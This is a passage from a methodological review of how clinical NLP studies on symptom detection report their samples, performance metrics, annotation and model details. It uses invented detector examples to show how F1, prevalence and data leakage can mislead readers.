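Deliberate over-sampling is probably the easiest of these details to overlook. Shao and colleagues built models that score each veteran's risk of dementia. Experts then read the records of 600 Black and 600 White veterans without a dementia diagnosis, and found possible or probable dementia in 15.3% of the Black veterans and 9.5% of the White veterans. But the team had picked two-thirds of these veterans from the top quarter of risk scores, which was a sensible way to find enough cases. After correcting for this, they estimated that 4.1% of Black veterans and 3.6% of White veterans without a diagnosis had dementia, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely.

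The paper explains this, but its abstract gives 15.3% and 9.5% as the "overall" figures. Anyone who read only the abstract would overestimate undiagnosed dementia among Black veterans by a factor of nearly four and would think the overall difference between the groups was much larger than it probably is.

### Poor reading or poor recording?

A symptom detector can miss more cases in one group of patients than in another because the software overlooks more of the symptoms recorded in that group's notes, or because clinicians record fewer of that group's symptoms. Suppose a hospital has three groups of patients, and 300 people in each are breathless.

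| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless patients | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Breathless patients whose clinicians recorded it | 270 | 270 | 210 |
| Patients the detector finds | 243 | 189 | 189 |
| Recall, measured against the notes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Share of all breathless patients found | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The hospital would count 189 patients in each of groups B and C. The developers need to fix the software for group B, but it works as well for group C as it does for group A. For group C, the hospital needs to look at what clinicians ask about and write down. Researchers usually evaluate the software by comparing its output with human labels made from the same notes, which could reveal the problem in group B but not the one in group C. If they published only one recall figure for all patients, readers would not see either problem.

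Scharp, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applying natural language processing to understand symptoms among older adults*, provide the most direct evidence on differences in recorded symptoms. They used an algorithm to look for eight other kinds of symptom, such as anxiety, dizziness and constipation, in about 1.1 million home-care notes on 29,981 older patients with urinary incontinence. About 29% of care episodes had at least one of these recorded. The odds of this were lower in episodes for Black (odds ratio 0.69), Asian or Pacific Islander (0.74) and Hispanic (0.91) patients than in those for White patients.

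If 30% of White patients' episodes had a recorded symptom, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean about 23% of Black patients' episodes did. This gap is substantial and, with nearly 30,000 patients, very unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Clinicians may have asked some patients fewer questions or written down fewer of the answers. The patients may really have had fewer of these symptoms, or the algorithm may have missed more of the wording in some patients' notes. The algorithm's average precision of 0.92 can't rule out this last possibility, because precision measures false alarms rather than missed cases. Measuring recall for each group on labelled notes would help to settle the question.

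Detecting the problem in group C requires information from outside the notes, and patients are the obvious source. In a 2008 study that the 2019 review covers, Pakhomov and colleagues compared clinical notes with forms that patients had filled in. Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 for chest pain and 0.46 for breathlessness. Gori and colleagues similarly compared notes on incontinence with patients' survey answers. With enough patients, researchers could split these comparisons by sex, age or ethnicity to find out whose symptoms go unrecorded.

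The evidence that software performs worse on some groups' notes is weaker. Shao and colleagues trained separate models for Black and White veterans. When they flagged the top tenth of risk scores, sensitivity was 0.61 for Black veterans (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.76) and 0.43 for White veterans (0.24 to 0.67). These intervals overlap too much to conclude that one model is more sensitive than the other. Rahman and colleagues write that using separate models improved detection for Black patients, but Shao's study can't show this because the team didn't train a single model on both groups for comparison.

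This result has other limits as evidence about symptom detection. The models used diagnosis codes, procedures and prescriptions as well as text, and about 97% of the veterans in the training sample were men. The experts also judged dementia from the records, so they couldn't identify it when nobody had documented the signs, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. If clinicians document dementia less in one group, that group is like group C, and the sensitivity figures wouldn't show it.

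A more recent test, *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026), concerns social circumstances, not symptoms. The researchers wanted half of their sample at the University of Florida's health system to be Black, but only 22.7% was, partly because fewer Black patients answered the research survey. They couldn't analyse Hispanic or Asian patients separately because staff had recorded these categories too rarely and inconsistently. They report that the system performed poorly on new or more diverse groups of patients, and suspect that differences in vocabulary, documentation style and patient mix were the cause.

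Evidence on children is scarce too. In *Leveraging Unstructured Data in Electronic Health Records to Detect Adverse Events*, Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) searched six databases, screened 984 records and found nine studies that used free text to detect harm from medicines in children.

The two problems can be hard to separate because the way clinicians write affects how well software reads their notes. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* (2023) includes examples of sceptical phrasing, such as a note that a patient "claims he had fever in past, but no thermometer in use". A labeller has to decide whether this counts as fever, and a program that treats "claims" as a sign of doubt would probably leave the fever out. If clinicians use such words more for some groups than for others, applying the same rule to everyone would still miss more symptoms in those groups.

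### Are demographics relevant to reading text?

A developer might object that the software processes only the text of the notes. "Denies chest pain" means the same in the notes of a man of 30 and a woman of 80, so a table of ages and ethnicities doesn't show whether the program handles negation.

This is a fair point about narrow claims, such as when testing a negation rule on isolated sentences, where the type of note and the specialty probably matter more than the patients' ages. Published evidence partly supports this, since the differences between types of note are clearer than any difference in reading accuracy between demographic groups.

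But most symptom studies make broader claims, usually about how many patients have a symptom or how well a hospital could find them. Overall recall is an average over whoever was in the sample. If a detector finds 92% of cases in a group that supplies nine-tenths of all cases, and 70% in everybody else, its overall recall is still 0.90. Some systems also use demographics directly, as Shao and colleagues did when they gave their models each veteran's age and sex. Developers can also test the objection by publishing recall for each group. Similar figures would show that demographics made little difference to their system.

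Researchers may also lack the patient details they would need to report. Data holders remove names, addresses and other identifying details before they share notes, and sometimes they remove demographics too. MTSamples, the public collection of transcriptions that Bai and colleagues used, has no table of patients. One study in the 2019 review used two shared sets of de-identified notes, and the reviewers could give a number of patients for only one set.

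De-identification does not always explain missing demographics. MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, links its de-identified notes to each patient's sex and ethnicity. In the review by Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 13 of the 18 studies that used MIMIC-III did not report demographics. The reviewers still rated most of the 65 papers without demographics as "low risk of bias", because a paper could fail one of the six items and keep that rating.

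Even hospitals with full access to patient records have gaps in their data. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025) used a statistical method to estimate race and ethnicity because so many patients had none recorded. Such methods use names and addresses, so they don't work on de-identified notes. Very small samples also raise a privacy problem, because a detailed table about 33 men with the same cancer could identify some of them.

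Despite these problems, a team can still describe the data it has, or state that the data holder supplied no demographics. A good description can be short. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 for automated LUTS scoring* (2026), a study of urinary symptoms, explains in two paragraphs that physicians wrote the notes in Korean during routine outpatient visits, that they tried to keep the patients' own words, and that one of the two analyses included only men.

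At a minimum, a paper on symptom detection should state:

- the number of patients and the number of notes, separately for development and testing
- who was eligible, and how the researchers chose patients and notes from those available
- whether they over-sampled likely cases, and how common the symptom was before they did so
- the patients' age, sex and ethnicity, or the fact that these were unavailable
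- the care setting, the specialty and some indication of how ill the patients were
- the types of note, with a count of each, and the profession of the people who wrote them
- the language of the notes and the dates they cover
- the results for each main type of note and for each patient group large enough to analyse, with the counts behind them

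## What do the published performance figures leave out?

Some papers give no performance figures. Kersloot and colleagues excluded 68 of 256 papers (27%) for this reason, and Wang and colleagues found no metrics for the NLP in 35 of their 123 cancer papers. The 2019 symptom review has the lowest rate, with two papers out of 27. In one of those two, Tamang and colleagues searched about 308,000 notes on cancer patients and detected pain in 75% of emergency visits and nausea in 54%. They did not evaluate the part of their software that found symptoms, so readers can't tell whether the true figure for nausea is nearer 40% or 70%.

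Wang and colleagues found that metrics were most often missing from papers that aimed to improve patient care. Fifteen of these (56%) reported none, compared with 21% of the papers that aimed at research. Even allowing for teams that had already published an evaluation, one would hope that patient-care papers would report metrics more often than research papers, since mistakes in patient care can do more direct harm.

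Of the 25 symptom studies that included an evaluation, only six compared the system with another algorithm. Most of the others compared it with human review, which shows how often the system was right but not whether a simple keyword search would have done as well.

### Which measures papers report

Of the 77 papers that Kersloot and colleagues kept, 68 reported recall, 66 precision and 57 an F-score, but only 11 reported accuracy and six specificity. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Applied to Radiology Reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covered the same 164 papers as Davidson and colleagues and found that 47% reported precision and recall. Some papers gave a single measure, such as accuracy or F1, which the reviewers thought was probably the team's best result.

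The 2019 symptom review lists the main metrics for each of its 27 papers. Ten entries have both precision and recall, and only one of those ten also has specificity. (The papers themselves may contain more.)

Researchers have reasonable grounds for leaving out specificity. Those who score individual mentions have no natural count of true negatives, because almost every stretch of text in a note is a place where the software correctly found nothing. Many also follow the conventions of shared competitions, in which every team runs its system on the same notes with the same labels. F1 works well for ranking systems under those conditions, but it is much less informative about how a system would do on different notes.

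### Three detectors with the same F1

The invented breathlessness detector from the first section had an F1 of 0.893 on 1,000 notes, 300 of which recorded breathlessness. It is detector A below, alongside two others with the same F1 on the same notes.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 270 | 243 | 297 |
| Cases missed | 30 | 57 | 3 |
| False alarms | 35 | 1 | 68 |
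| Recall | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.885 | 0.996 | 0.814 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| F1 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

Detector B misses 19 times as many cases as detector C. A team looking for a rare drug reaction would probably want C and have a person check the alerts, while a team that needs a list of breathless patients with few false positives would want B. If the papers gave only F1, neither team could tell which detector to choose. In practice, the 2019 review lists only an F-measure of 0.95 for the study of pain in 33 men with prostate cancer.

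### From 30% to 2%

Now suppose a hospital runs detector A on 10,000 notes from a general clinic, where only 2% of notes record breathlessness. Recall and specificity stay the same.

| | Test set (30% prevalence) | Clinic (2% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Notes with breathlessness | 300 | 200 |
| True positives | 270 | 180 |
| False negatives | 30 | 20 |
| False positives | 35 | 490 |
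| True negatives | 665 | 9,310 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.885 | 0.269 |
| F1 | 0.893 | 0.414 |
| Accuracy | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Nearly three-quarters of the alerts are now false. The detector still wrongly flags 5% of non-cases, but there are 49 non-cases for every case instead of about two. Accuracy rises slightly because the detector is better at non-cases than at cases, and the clinic has a higher proportion of non-cases.

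The general formula follows from the definition of precision. Out of N notes, the true positives number N × prevalence × recall, and the false positives number N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). N cancels out:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

In the clinic, detector A's precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.269. To keep its original precision of 0.885 at 2% prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 0.998. By the same calculation, precision would be about 0.92 for detector B and 0.17 for detector C. Their identical F1 scores don't show this difference.

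A reader needs recall, specificity and the symptom's prevalence in a new setting to work out what precision to expect there. Most NLP papers report precision and recall, but the reader can calculate specificity from these only if the paper also states the prevalence in its test set.

The formula assumes that recall and specificity stay constant, but they often change between settings. Patients in a general clinic may have milder breathlessness, which clinicians mention briefly or in vaguer words, so recall could fall. Specificity could rise, because many of the clinic's notes will be about rashes or sore knees and never mention breathing. It may rise a lot if the original researchers picked their test notes by keyword, because such a sample contains many difficult negatives like "denies shortness of breath". With a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.95, precision at the clinic would be about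 0.65. The 0.269 therefore illustrates how much prevalence matters, and the clinic's actual precision has to be measured on labelled notes from the clinic.

### How certain is a recall of 0.90?

A random sample of 1,000 notes from the same clinic would contain about 20 with breathlessness. If the detector found 18 of them, its recall would be 0.90 again, but this figure would be far less certain than one from 300 cases. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and here gives an upper limit of 1.03, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

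(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of true cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 out of 20, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with a detector that misses anywhere from 3% to 30% of cases. The 980 other notes do not narrow this interval, because recall depends only on the true cases.

Readers can calculate the confidence interval themselves if they know the number of cases, but Rahman and colleagues found that many papers do not report even the size of the test set. Kersloot and colleagues describe an extreme example in which a test set of 100 items has one true case and the system finds it without any false alarms. The F-score is 1.0, but the Wilson interval for recall runs from 0.21 to 1.

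These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. The prostate cancer study used 4,409 notes from 33 men, and notes about the same man probably resemble each other in wording, author and type of pain. An interval calculated as if the notes were independent would be too narrow for estimating how the system performs on new patients. Researchers can correct for this by resampling whole patients rather than single notes.

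Papers that compare systems also seldom test whether the difference is statistically significant or publish how far the systems' results overlap. Suppose a rival detector finds 276 of the 300 cases in the test set, six more than detector A. If it found every case that A found plus six others, a standard test for paired results (McNemar's exact test) gives a p-value of 0.03, which is some evidence of a real difference. If it found 21 cases that A missed but missed 15 that A found, the p-value is about 0.4. Recall is 0.92 against 0.90 in both situations, so readers can't tell them apart unless the researchers report the test or the overlap. In Kersloot's sample, 24 of the 77 papers compared systems, and four of those tested for statistical significance. Casey and colleagues likewise found very few such tests in radiology.

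### Rebuilding the four counts

Readers can sometimes recover the full table of true and false positives and negatives from partial figures. The easiest case is a paper with the number of notes, the number of positive notes, recall and precision. For detector A:

- true positives = 0.90 × 300 = 270
- false negatives = 300 − 270 = 30
- false positives = 270 × (1 − 0.885) / 0.885 = 35
- true negatives = 1,000 − 300 − 35 = 665

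If a paper gives recall, specificity and accuracy but not the number of positive notes, the prevalence is (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity). For detector A that is (0.935 − 0.95) / (0.90 − 0.95), or 30%. The result is sensitive to rounding, though. If the researchers had rounded the accuracy to 0.94, the formula would give 20%.

Two papers from the 2019 review differ in how much a reader can work out from their published figures. Hazlehurst and colleagues, who looked for reactions to vaccines, reported a sensitivity of 0.75, a specificity of 0.97, a precision of 0.89 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 0.92. These four figures are consistent only if between about 24% and 27% of the test cases were real reactions, so a reader who knows the size of the test set can estimate the original counts. Friedman and colleagues reported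 an accuracy of 0.93, a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93 for processing discharge summaries. Because sensitivity and specificity are almost equal, accuracy would be about the same whatever share of the cases were positive, so a reader can't estimate the counts from these figures.

Readers also cannot reconstruct the counts from precision, recall and F1 alone. F1 is calculated from the other two, so it adds no information, and none of the three depends on true negatives. Detector A would have the same three scores if it had produced its 35 false alarms on 9,700 notes without breathlessness instead of 700, but its specificity would rise to above 0.996. If researchers publish only the mean of several symptoms or test runs, many different sets of counts could produce the same mean.

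### An F-score that doesn't fit

Even a paper that reports all three of the usual measures can be hard to interpret. The 2019 review lists a system for US veterans' notes with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.74 and an F-score of 0.80, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.77. The reviewers copied the numbers correctly. *General Symptom Extraction from VA Electronic Medical Notes*, by Divita, Luo and colleagues, gives the same three figures in both its abstract and its results table, without explaining the discrepancy.

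Averaging over the five random data splits on which the team tested the model can't explain the reported F-score, because F1 never exceeds the ordinary average of precision and recall. The mean F1 could therefore be at most 0.77 (or just under 0.775, allowing for rounding). F0.5, a version of the F-score that gives more weight to precision, would be 0.79, which doesn't match either. Nor does the average of the F-scores for symptoms and non-symptoms, which would be 0.82 or 0.84, depending on the weights, given the numbers of each in the paper. The most likely explanation is a misprint, but readers can't tell which figure is wrong. If the F-score is wrong, it should be 0.77. If it is right, either precision was really 0.87 or recall was really 0.80, which would mean the model missed 20 of every 100 symptoms rather than 26.

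Divita and colleagues give enough detail to roughly reconstruct their model's results, which most papers don't. Their software used a dictionary and rules to propose phrases that might be symptoms, then filtered them with a trained model. The model's data contained 5,819 true symptoms and 10,534 other phrases, a tenth of which the team held out for testing. If the reported precision and recall are right, the model found about 431 of 582 symptoms and wrongly accepted about 108 of 1,053 other phrases, which gives a specificity of 0.90.

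The prevalence in this test was therefore 36%. But Divita and colleagues write that the dictionary and rules initially produced about nine false candidates for every true one, a prevalence of about 10%. They may have improved the rules before they assembled the data. If the finished system still had to filter nine false candidates for each true one, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 0.45.

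In the 948 labelled notes, people had marked about six symptoms per note. When the team ran the system on 964,105 randomly chosen records, it found symptoms in only 19,914 documents, or about 2% if each record was one document. The labelled notes came from 164 document types that the team had selected in advance, which may account for part of the difference. Either way, precision measured on notes with many symptoms is a poor guide to precision on records where the system rarely finds any.

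### What counts as a correct answer

A score also depends on rules that papers often leave out, such as how closely the software's answer must match the label. Suppose a labeller marks "severe pain in left knee" and the software marks only "pain". This is a true positive under partial matching but two errors under exact matching, because the software missed the labelled phrase and produced one that nobody labelled. If a system returns 100 phrases for 100 labelled symptoms, with 70 exact matches, 20 partial matches and 10 false alarms, its precision and recall are both 0.90 under partial matching and 0.70 under exact matching. Divita and colleagues counted any overlap as a match.

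Scores also depend on what the software has to get right about each symptom. In *Detection of infectious symptoms from VA emergency department* (2012), Matheny and colleagues reported an F-measure of 0.87 for finding symptoms. It fell to 0.64 when the system also had to identify whether the note recorded the symptom as present, absent or uncertain. The lower figure measures something closer to what most users need. The paper's abstract gives both figures, but the results table in the 2019 review lists only 0.87.

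Divita and colleagues reviewed 200 of their false positives and also found that mishandled negation was the main problem, accounting for 57%. Another 16% could plausibly have been real symptoms that the labellers had not marked, so the published precision may be slightly too low. Readers can't identify either problem from precision alone, and Kersloot and colleagues found that most papers had no error analysis.

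The unit of analysis can change the results even more. Detector A has a specificity of 0.95 per note. Suppose a hospital wants a list of breathless patients and includes anyone with at least one flagged note. If the errors were independent, a patient with 20 notes and no breathlessness would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20), so specificity per patient would be only 0.36 for people with that many notes. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when clinicians copy the same sentence from note to note, so the true figure would probably be higher, but readers can't calculate it from the per-note results.

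Researchers have to measure performance per patient directly, but only 20 of the 123 cancer papers in Wang's review did. Others did not make clear which unit they used to measure performance, particularly those that extracted data from pathology reports, where one patient may have several reports that contradict each other. Divita and colleagues could not calculate results per note or per patient because they had shuffled the phrases from all the notes before dividing them into training and test sets. The shuffling also put phrases from the same note in both sets, which probably inflated the scores.

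Using different measures for software and people also makes them hard to compare. Casey and colleagues found that in many radiology studies, the measure of agreement between labellers was not directly comparable to the measure of the system's performance. A reader of such a study can't tell whether an F1 of 0.90 is close to human performance or well short of it.

Averaging across symptoms can hide poor results for the rare ones. Suppose a system finds 855 of 900 mentions of pain but only 6 of 20 mentions of appetite loss. Its micro-averaged recall is 0.94 (861 of 920), and its macro-averaged recall is 0.63, the mean of 0.95 and 0.30. A paper that reports only "recall 0.94" is correct but misleads readers interested in appetite loss. In real notes, Matheny and colleagues found that most of the symptoms their system detected very well were common ones such as chest pain and nausea, while those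 with the poorest recall, such as anorexia (loss of appetite), were uncommon. A macro-average can show that a system does poorly on some symptoms, but readers need the results for each symptom to know which ones.

### Thresholds and best models

Many classifiers score each note or mention, and the researchers choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. A higher threshold usually gives better precision and worse recall. In one of the 27 symptom studies, Patel and colleagues set the threshold so that precision would be at least 0.90 for three kinds of instability in psychiatric notes. Recall was then 0.73 for mood instability, 0.61 for emotional instability and 0.46 for affective instability. This was reasonable for studying what happens to patients with unstable mood, because it kept most false cases out of the group, but it is less suitable for measuring how common the problem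 is. The team found mood instability in 12.1% of patients, which probably underestimates how many had it in their notes.

Readers can make sense of these numbers because the threshold rule is public. Without it, they might conclude that the software could not find more cases. The area under the curve summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not show how the system performs at the one in use. Researchers also need to choose the threshold on notes outside the test set, or they will tune it to that set's quirks. Only 14 of the 65 geriatric studies gave the size of a validation set, the portion of data usually kept for such choices, although some used cross-validation instead.

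Reporting only the best of several models has a similar effect. Imagine 20 detectors that all have a true recall of 0.90, each tested on 20 cases. If their errors are independent, there is a more than 90% chance that at least one finds all 20 cases. A paper about that detector would report a recall of 1.0. In practice, models tested on the same notes tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Testing the best model on new notes corrects the problem, as McMurry and colleagues did after choosing among their 20 strategies.

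These choices also affect reviews. Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing for Information Extraction From Electronic Health Records*, compared types of model across 33 cancer studies. They had to rely on F1 because inconsistent reporting limited the other measures they could calculate. They took the best model of each type from each paper, which favours types with more models tested. One paper had tested 18 transformers (the family of language models that includes BERT) against a single older model. Where papers offered a choice, they used exact-match and macro-averaged scores, but scores from the other papers could have been calculated either way.

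The largest reported difference was an average lead of 0.23 in F1 for transformers over hand-written rules across four studies, and it was not statistically significant. In two of these studies, transformers led by more than 0.45. In the other two, the difference was about 0.03, favouring transformers in one and rules in the other. The studies suggest that switching to a transformer sometimes improves F1 greatly and sometimes makes little difference, which a reader can't tell from the average alone.

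### The smallest useful set of figures

If a paper reports the number of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for each symptom, a reader can calculate recall, precision, specificity, F1, accuracy and the prevalence in the test set, along with a confidence interval for each proportion. A reader can also calculate these from the number of notes, the number of positive notes, and recall and precision given to three decimal places. Teams that score mentions and have no true negatives can report the other three counts and the number of notes they searched.

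A paper that reports the counts should also briefly state the unit counted, the matching rule, the treatment of negation, and the threshold and how the team chose it. It should separately report results that readers cannot derive from the counts, such as performance per patient when the counts are per note, performance at other thresholds, and whether one system is significantly better than another on the same notes.

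For a study of eleven symptoms, the counts come to 44 numbers, which fit easily in a supplementary table.

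## What is missing from the description of the method?

Suppose a second team wants to rebuild the breathlessness detector, and the paper describes it in one sentence: "We cleaned the text, extracted symptoms with a dictionary and handled negation." The team has to guess the details of each step, and two reasonable guesses can give different answers for the same patient.

### How often the pieces are missing

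Rahman and colleagues provide the most detailed counts, for their 65 studies of geriatric syndromes.

| What the researchers provided | Studies (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Number of people who labelled the notes | 33 |
| Size of the training set | 31 |
| Size of the test set | 24 |
| A value for inter-annotator agreement | 18 |
| The annotation guideline | 7 |
| A public dataset | 1 |

Two other teams offered their data on request.

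Kersloot and colleagues wrote that 57 of their 77 studies (74%) did not publish source code, but their results table is hard to reconcile with this. It lists 15 studies with published code, three with pseudocode (an outline of the program), one with plans to publish, and 20 that used an existing system and so had no new code to release. Excluding those 20 leaves 57, which may therefore be the number of studies that had their own code. If so, 42 of the 57 did not publish it, which is coincidentally also 74%.

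*Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 papers on abbreviations in clinical notes. It checked seven items inspired by Kersloot's recommendations: source code, links to outside datasets, a description of in-house data, performance metrics, error analysis, a confusion matrix and external validation. Only three papers met every item that applied to them, and ten gave no source code. This is a little disappointing, because ten of the 19 papers used the same public collection of abbreviations, so confidentiality was less of an obstacle than usual.

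### From raw text to a symptom

Developers usually start by cleaning the text. In Rahman's review, 14 studies reported removing stop words, common words that supposedly carry little meaning. NLTK, the library that the studies used most often, has a standard English list that includes "no" and "not". A team that applies this list turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". A team that keeps negative words avoids this, but both could truthfully write that they removed stop words.

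The order of the steps matters too. Fifteen studies changed the case of the text, usually to lower case. Kugic and colleagues give the example of a rule that finds abbreviations by looking for two or more capital letters in a row. It matches nothing if the notes have already been converted to lower case. The papers they reviewed also defined abbreviations differently. One team required at least half the letters to be capitals, and another ignored case. A lower-case "sob" for "shortness of breath" could count as an abbreviation under the second definition but not the first.

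Developers also have to choose a vocabulary. A dictionary for breathlessness might include "dyspnoea" and "short of breath", but they must also decide whether to include "winded", "puffed" and "can't catch her breath". Abbreviations may need context. "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, and a program that picks the wrong meaning could record arthritis for a patient who is only breathless. Teams that take their terms from a published vocabulary need to name the version, as Kersloot and colleagues recommend, because publishers add and remove terms.

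"Rule-based" is a very thin description of a method. Rahman and colleagues attribute the good results of such systems to repeated refinement, in which developers run the rules on labelled notes, read the errors and adjust the rules. The final list reflects many small decisions that a second team can't recover from a summary.

Besides trigger words, negation rules need a scope, which is how far a trigger's effect extends. One team might treat a symptom as negated if it appears within five words after "no" or "denies", while another might negate every symptom up to the end of the sentence.

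| Sentence | Five-word scope | Whole-sentence scope | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denies fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, headache or breathlessness" | Breathless | Not breathless | Not breathless |
| "No fever on arrival at the clinic, breathless since Tuesday" | Breathless | Not breathless | Breathless |

Each rule gets one sentence wrong, so neither is obviously the one the original team used. Only three of the 65 geriatric studies listed negation handling among their preprocessing steps, although others may have dealt with it later.

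### What the labellers agreed on

The second team also needs labels. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as evidence that their labels are sound. The invented example below shows why they should not report the raw percentage of agreement instead. Two people each label the same 100 notes for a common symptom and a rare one.

| | Breathlessness | Coughing up blood |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 25 | 1 |
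| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 65 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58 | 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76 | (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.11 |

The labellers agree on 90% of notes in both columns. But for coughing up blood, they agree on only one of the 11 notes that either of them marked, which lowers kappa.

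The same percentage agreement can give different values of kappa, depending on how often the annotators mark an item as present. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a neurologist and a pre-medical student labeled 100 notes for 17 kinds of neurological sign and symptom. They agreed on 1,535 of 1,700 decisions, or 90.3%. This would give a kappa of 0.81 if each had marked half the items as present, but 0.46 if each had marked a tenth.

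The agreement values in Rahman's review range from 0.49 to 0.97, but they are not all on the same scale. Ten studies used Cohen's kappa, three used Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers), three used F1 and one used simple pairwise agreement.

A high kappa shows only that the labellers applied the same rule, and a reader needs the guideline to know which rule it was. Eighteen of the geriatric studies gave an agreement value, but only seven provided the guideline. For example, one team might count only current breathlessness and mark 30 of 100 notes, while another also counts past episodes and marks the same 30 plus 15 more. Kappa could be 1.0 within each team, but it would be only 0.69 between them. A detector that reproduced the first team's labels perfectly would have a recall of 0.67 (30 of 45) on the second team's.

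Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, show how detailed a workable rule may need to be. They asked 12 LLMs ten yes-or-no questions about patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. One question was whether the patient had been in hospital for a respiratory reason. The first version of the instructions defined this in one sentence as a stay caused by an increase in pulmonary symptoms. The final version also counts fluid overload and heart failure, and excludes visits to the emergency room. Three physicians answered the questions using the final version, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. Physicians using the first version might have agreed with each other just as well, but many would probably have classified a stay for heart failure differently from these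 three.

Readers also need to know who settled the disagreements. In Hier's study, the neurologist reviewed all 165 disputed labels, keeping their own original answer in 93 cases and adopting the student's in 72. The process was not very independent, though the neurologist did not simply overrule the student. When the team later examined GPT-5.2's apparent false positives, some looked like valid findings that the human labels had missed.

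### When the same patient is on both sides

Readers also need to know how the researchers divided the notes into training and test sets. Shuffling individual notes can put the same patient in both sets, the flaw mentioned earlier in one of the geriatric studies. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

Randomly splitting notes can easily put notes from the same patient in both the training and test sets. If each patient has ten notes and the researchers randomly assign 80% of all notes to training, the chance that none of the patient's nine other notes is in the training set is roughly 0.2⁹ for any test note, or about one in two million. Even with two notes per patient, the patient's other note is in the training set for about 80% of test notes.

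A model might learn that notes mentioning a retired welder with two cats are positive for breathlessness. It would then do well on that man's notes in the test set, but what it had learned would be useless for other patients. Researchers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set.

In the geriatric study with this flaw, Du and colleagues looked for mild cognitive impairment in health records. They compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with models trained on labelled notes. Neither LLM beat the trained models, and combining both kinds of model by majority vote gave the best results.

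The leakage makes this comparison hard to interpret. A trained model can memorise details from hundreds of training notes, whereas an LLM that works from instructions and a few examples has little chance to. Leakage would therefore mainly help the trained models, which performed better. They may still have been better without leakage, but the study can't show by how much.

Hier and colleagues may have a milder version of this problem. They sampled notes rather than patients, and shuffled the notes when they trained and tested a smaller model, BioClinical ModernBERT, for comparison. If the same patient's notes were used for both training and testing, that would have inflated the model's scores. It still did worse than GPT-5.2, so any overlap probably didn't change which of the two ranked higher. Chen, Maddali and colleagues avoided the issue by using one note per patient and excluding from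 the test any patients whose notes they had used to write the prompts.

### Training settings, post-processing and versions

Trained models have settings that a second team would struggle to guess. Hier and colleagues reported the settings they used for ModernBERT, including three passes through the training data, the learning rate, and a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per note. Many older models of the same family accept only 512 tokens. All the notes in the study had more than 600 words, so a team that assumed the older limit would cut off the end of every note, where clinicians often write their assessment.

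The researchers counted a symptom as present if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.30. Someone who assumed the more common 0.50 would get fewer positives from the same model. Rahman and colleagues found that many studies also failed to explain how they handled rare conditions during training, for example by repeating positive notes or giving them more weight.

Post-processing, which changes the system's output before scoring, should be described in detail even though it may seem minor. Bai and colleagues published all 11 terms on the word list they used to delete doubtful symptoms and code descriptions, which is more than many teams do. One term is "normal", and the official description of the diagnosis code category for breathing problems is "Abnormalities of breathing". A program that searches for whole words would keep this description, but one that searches for the letters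 anywhere would delete it, because "abnormalities" contains "normal". Both are natural ways to program the filter, so a second team would need the code as well as the list.

Software versions also matter because "default settings" can change when a developer updates a program. A new default for the maximum length of a note, for example, could change the output even if the study's own code stayed the same. Hier and colleagues dealt with this well. One of their comparison tools, PhenoSnap, had no release number, so they gave the identifier of the exact copy of the code they downloaded.

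### Which model, exactly?

A team that uses an LLM has fewer parts to build, but it relies on a model that somebody else trained and may later change. The choice of model can greatly affect the results. When Bai and colleagues ran their finished instructions on two models, precision for symptoms was 0.63 with Llama 3.3-70B and 0.89 with gpt-oss-120B, while recall was almost the same (0.86 and 0.87).

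A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version used. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) explains that OpenAI gives dated names to versions of the same model, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an update to a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's computers) can change its weights, how it divides text into tokens, its hidden default instructions or the software that runs it.

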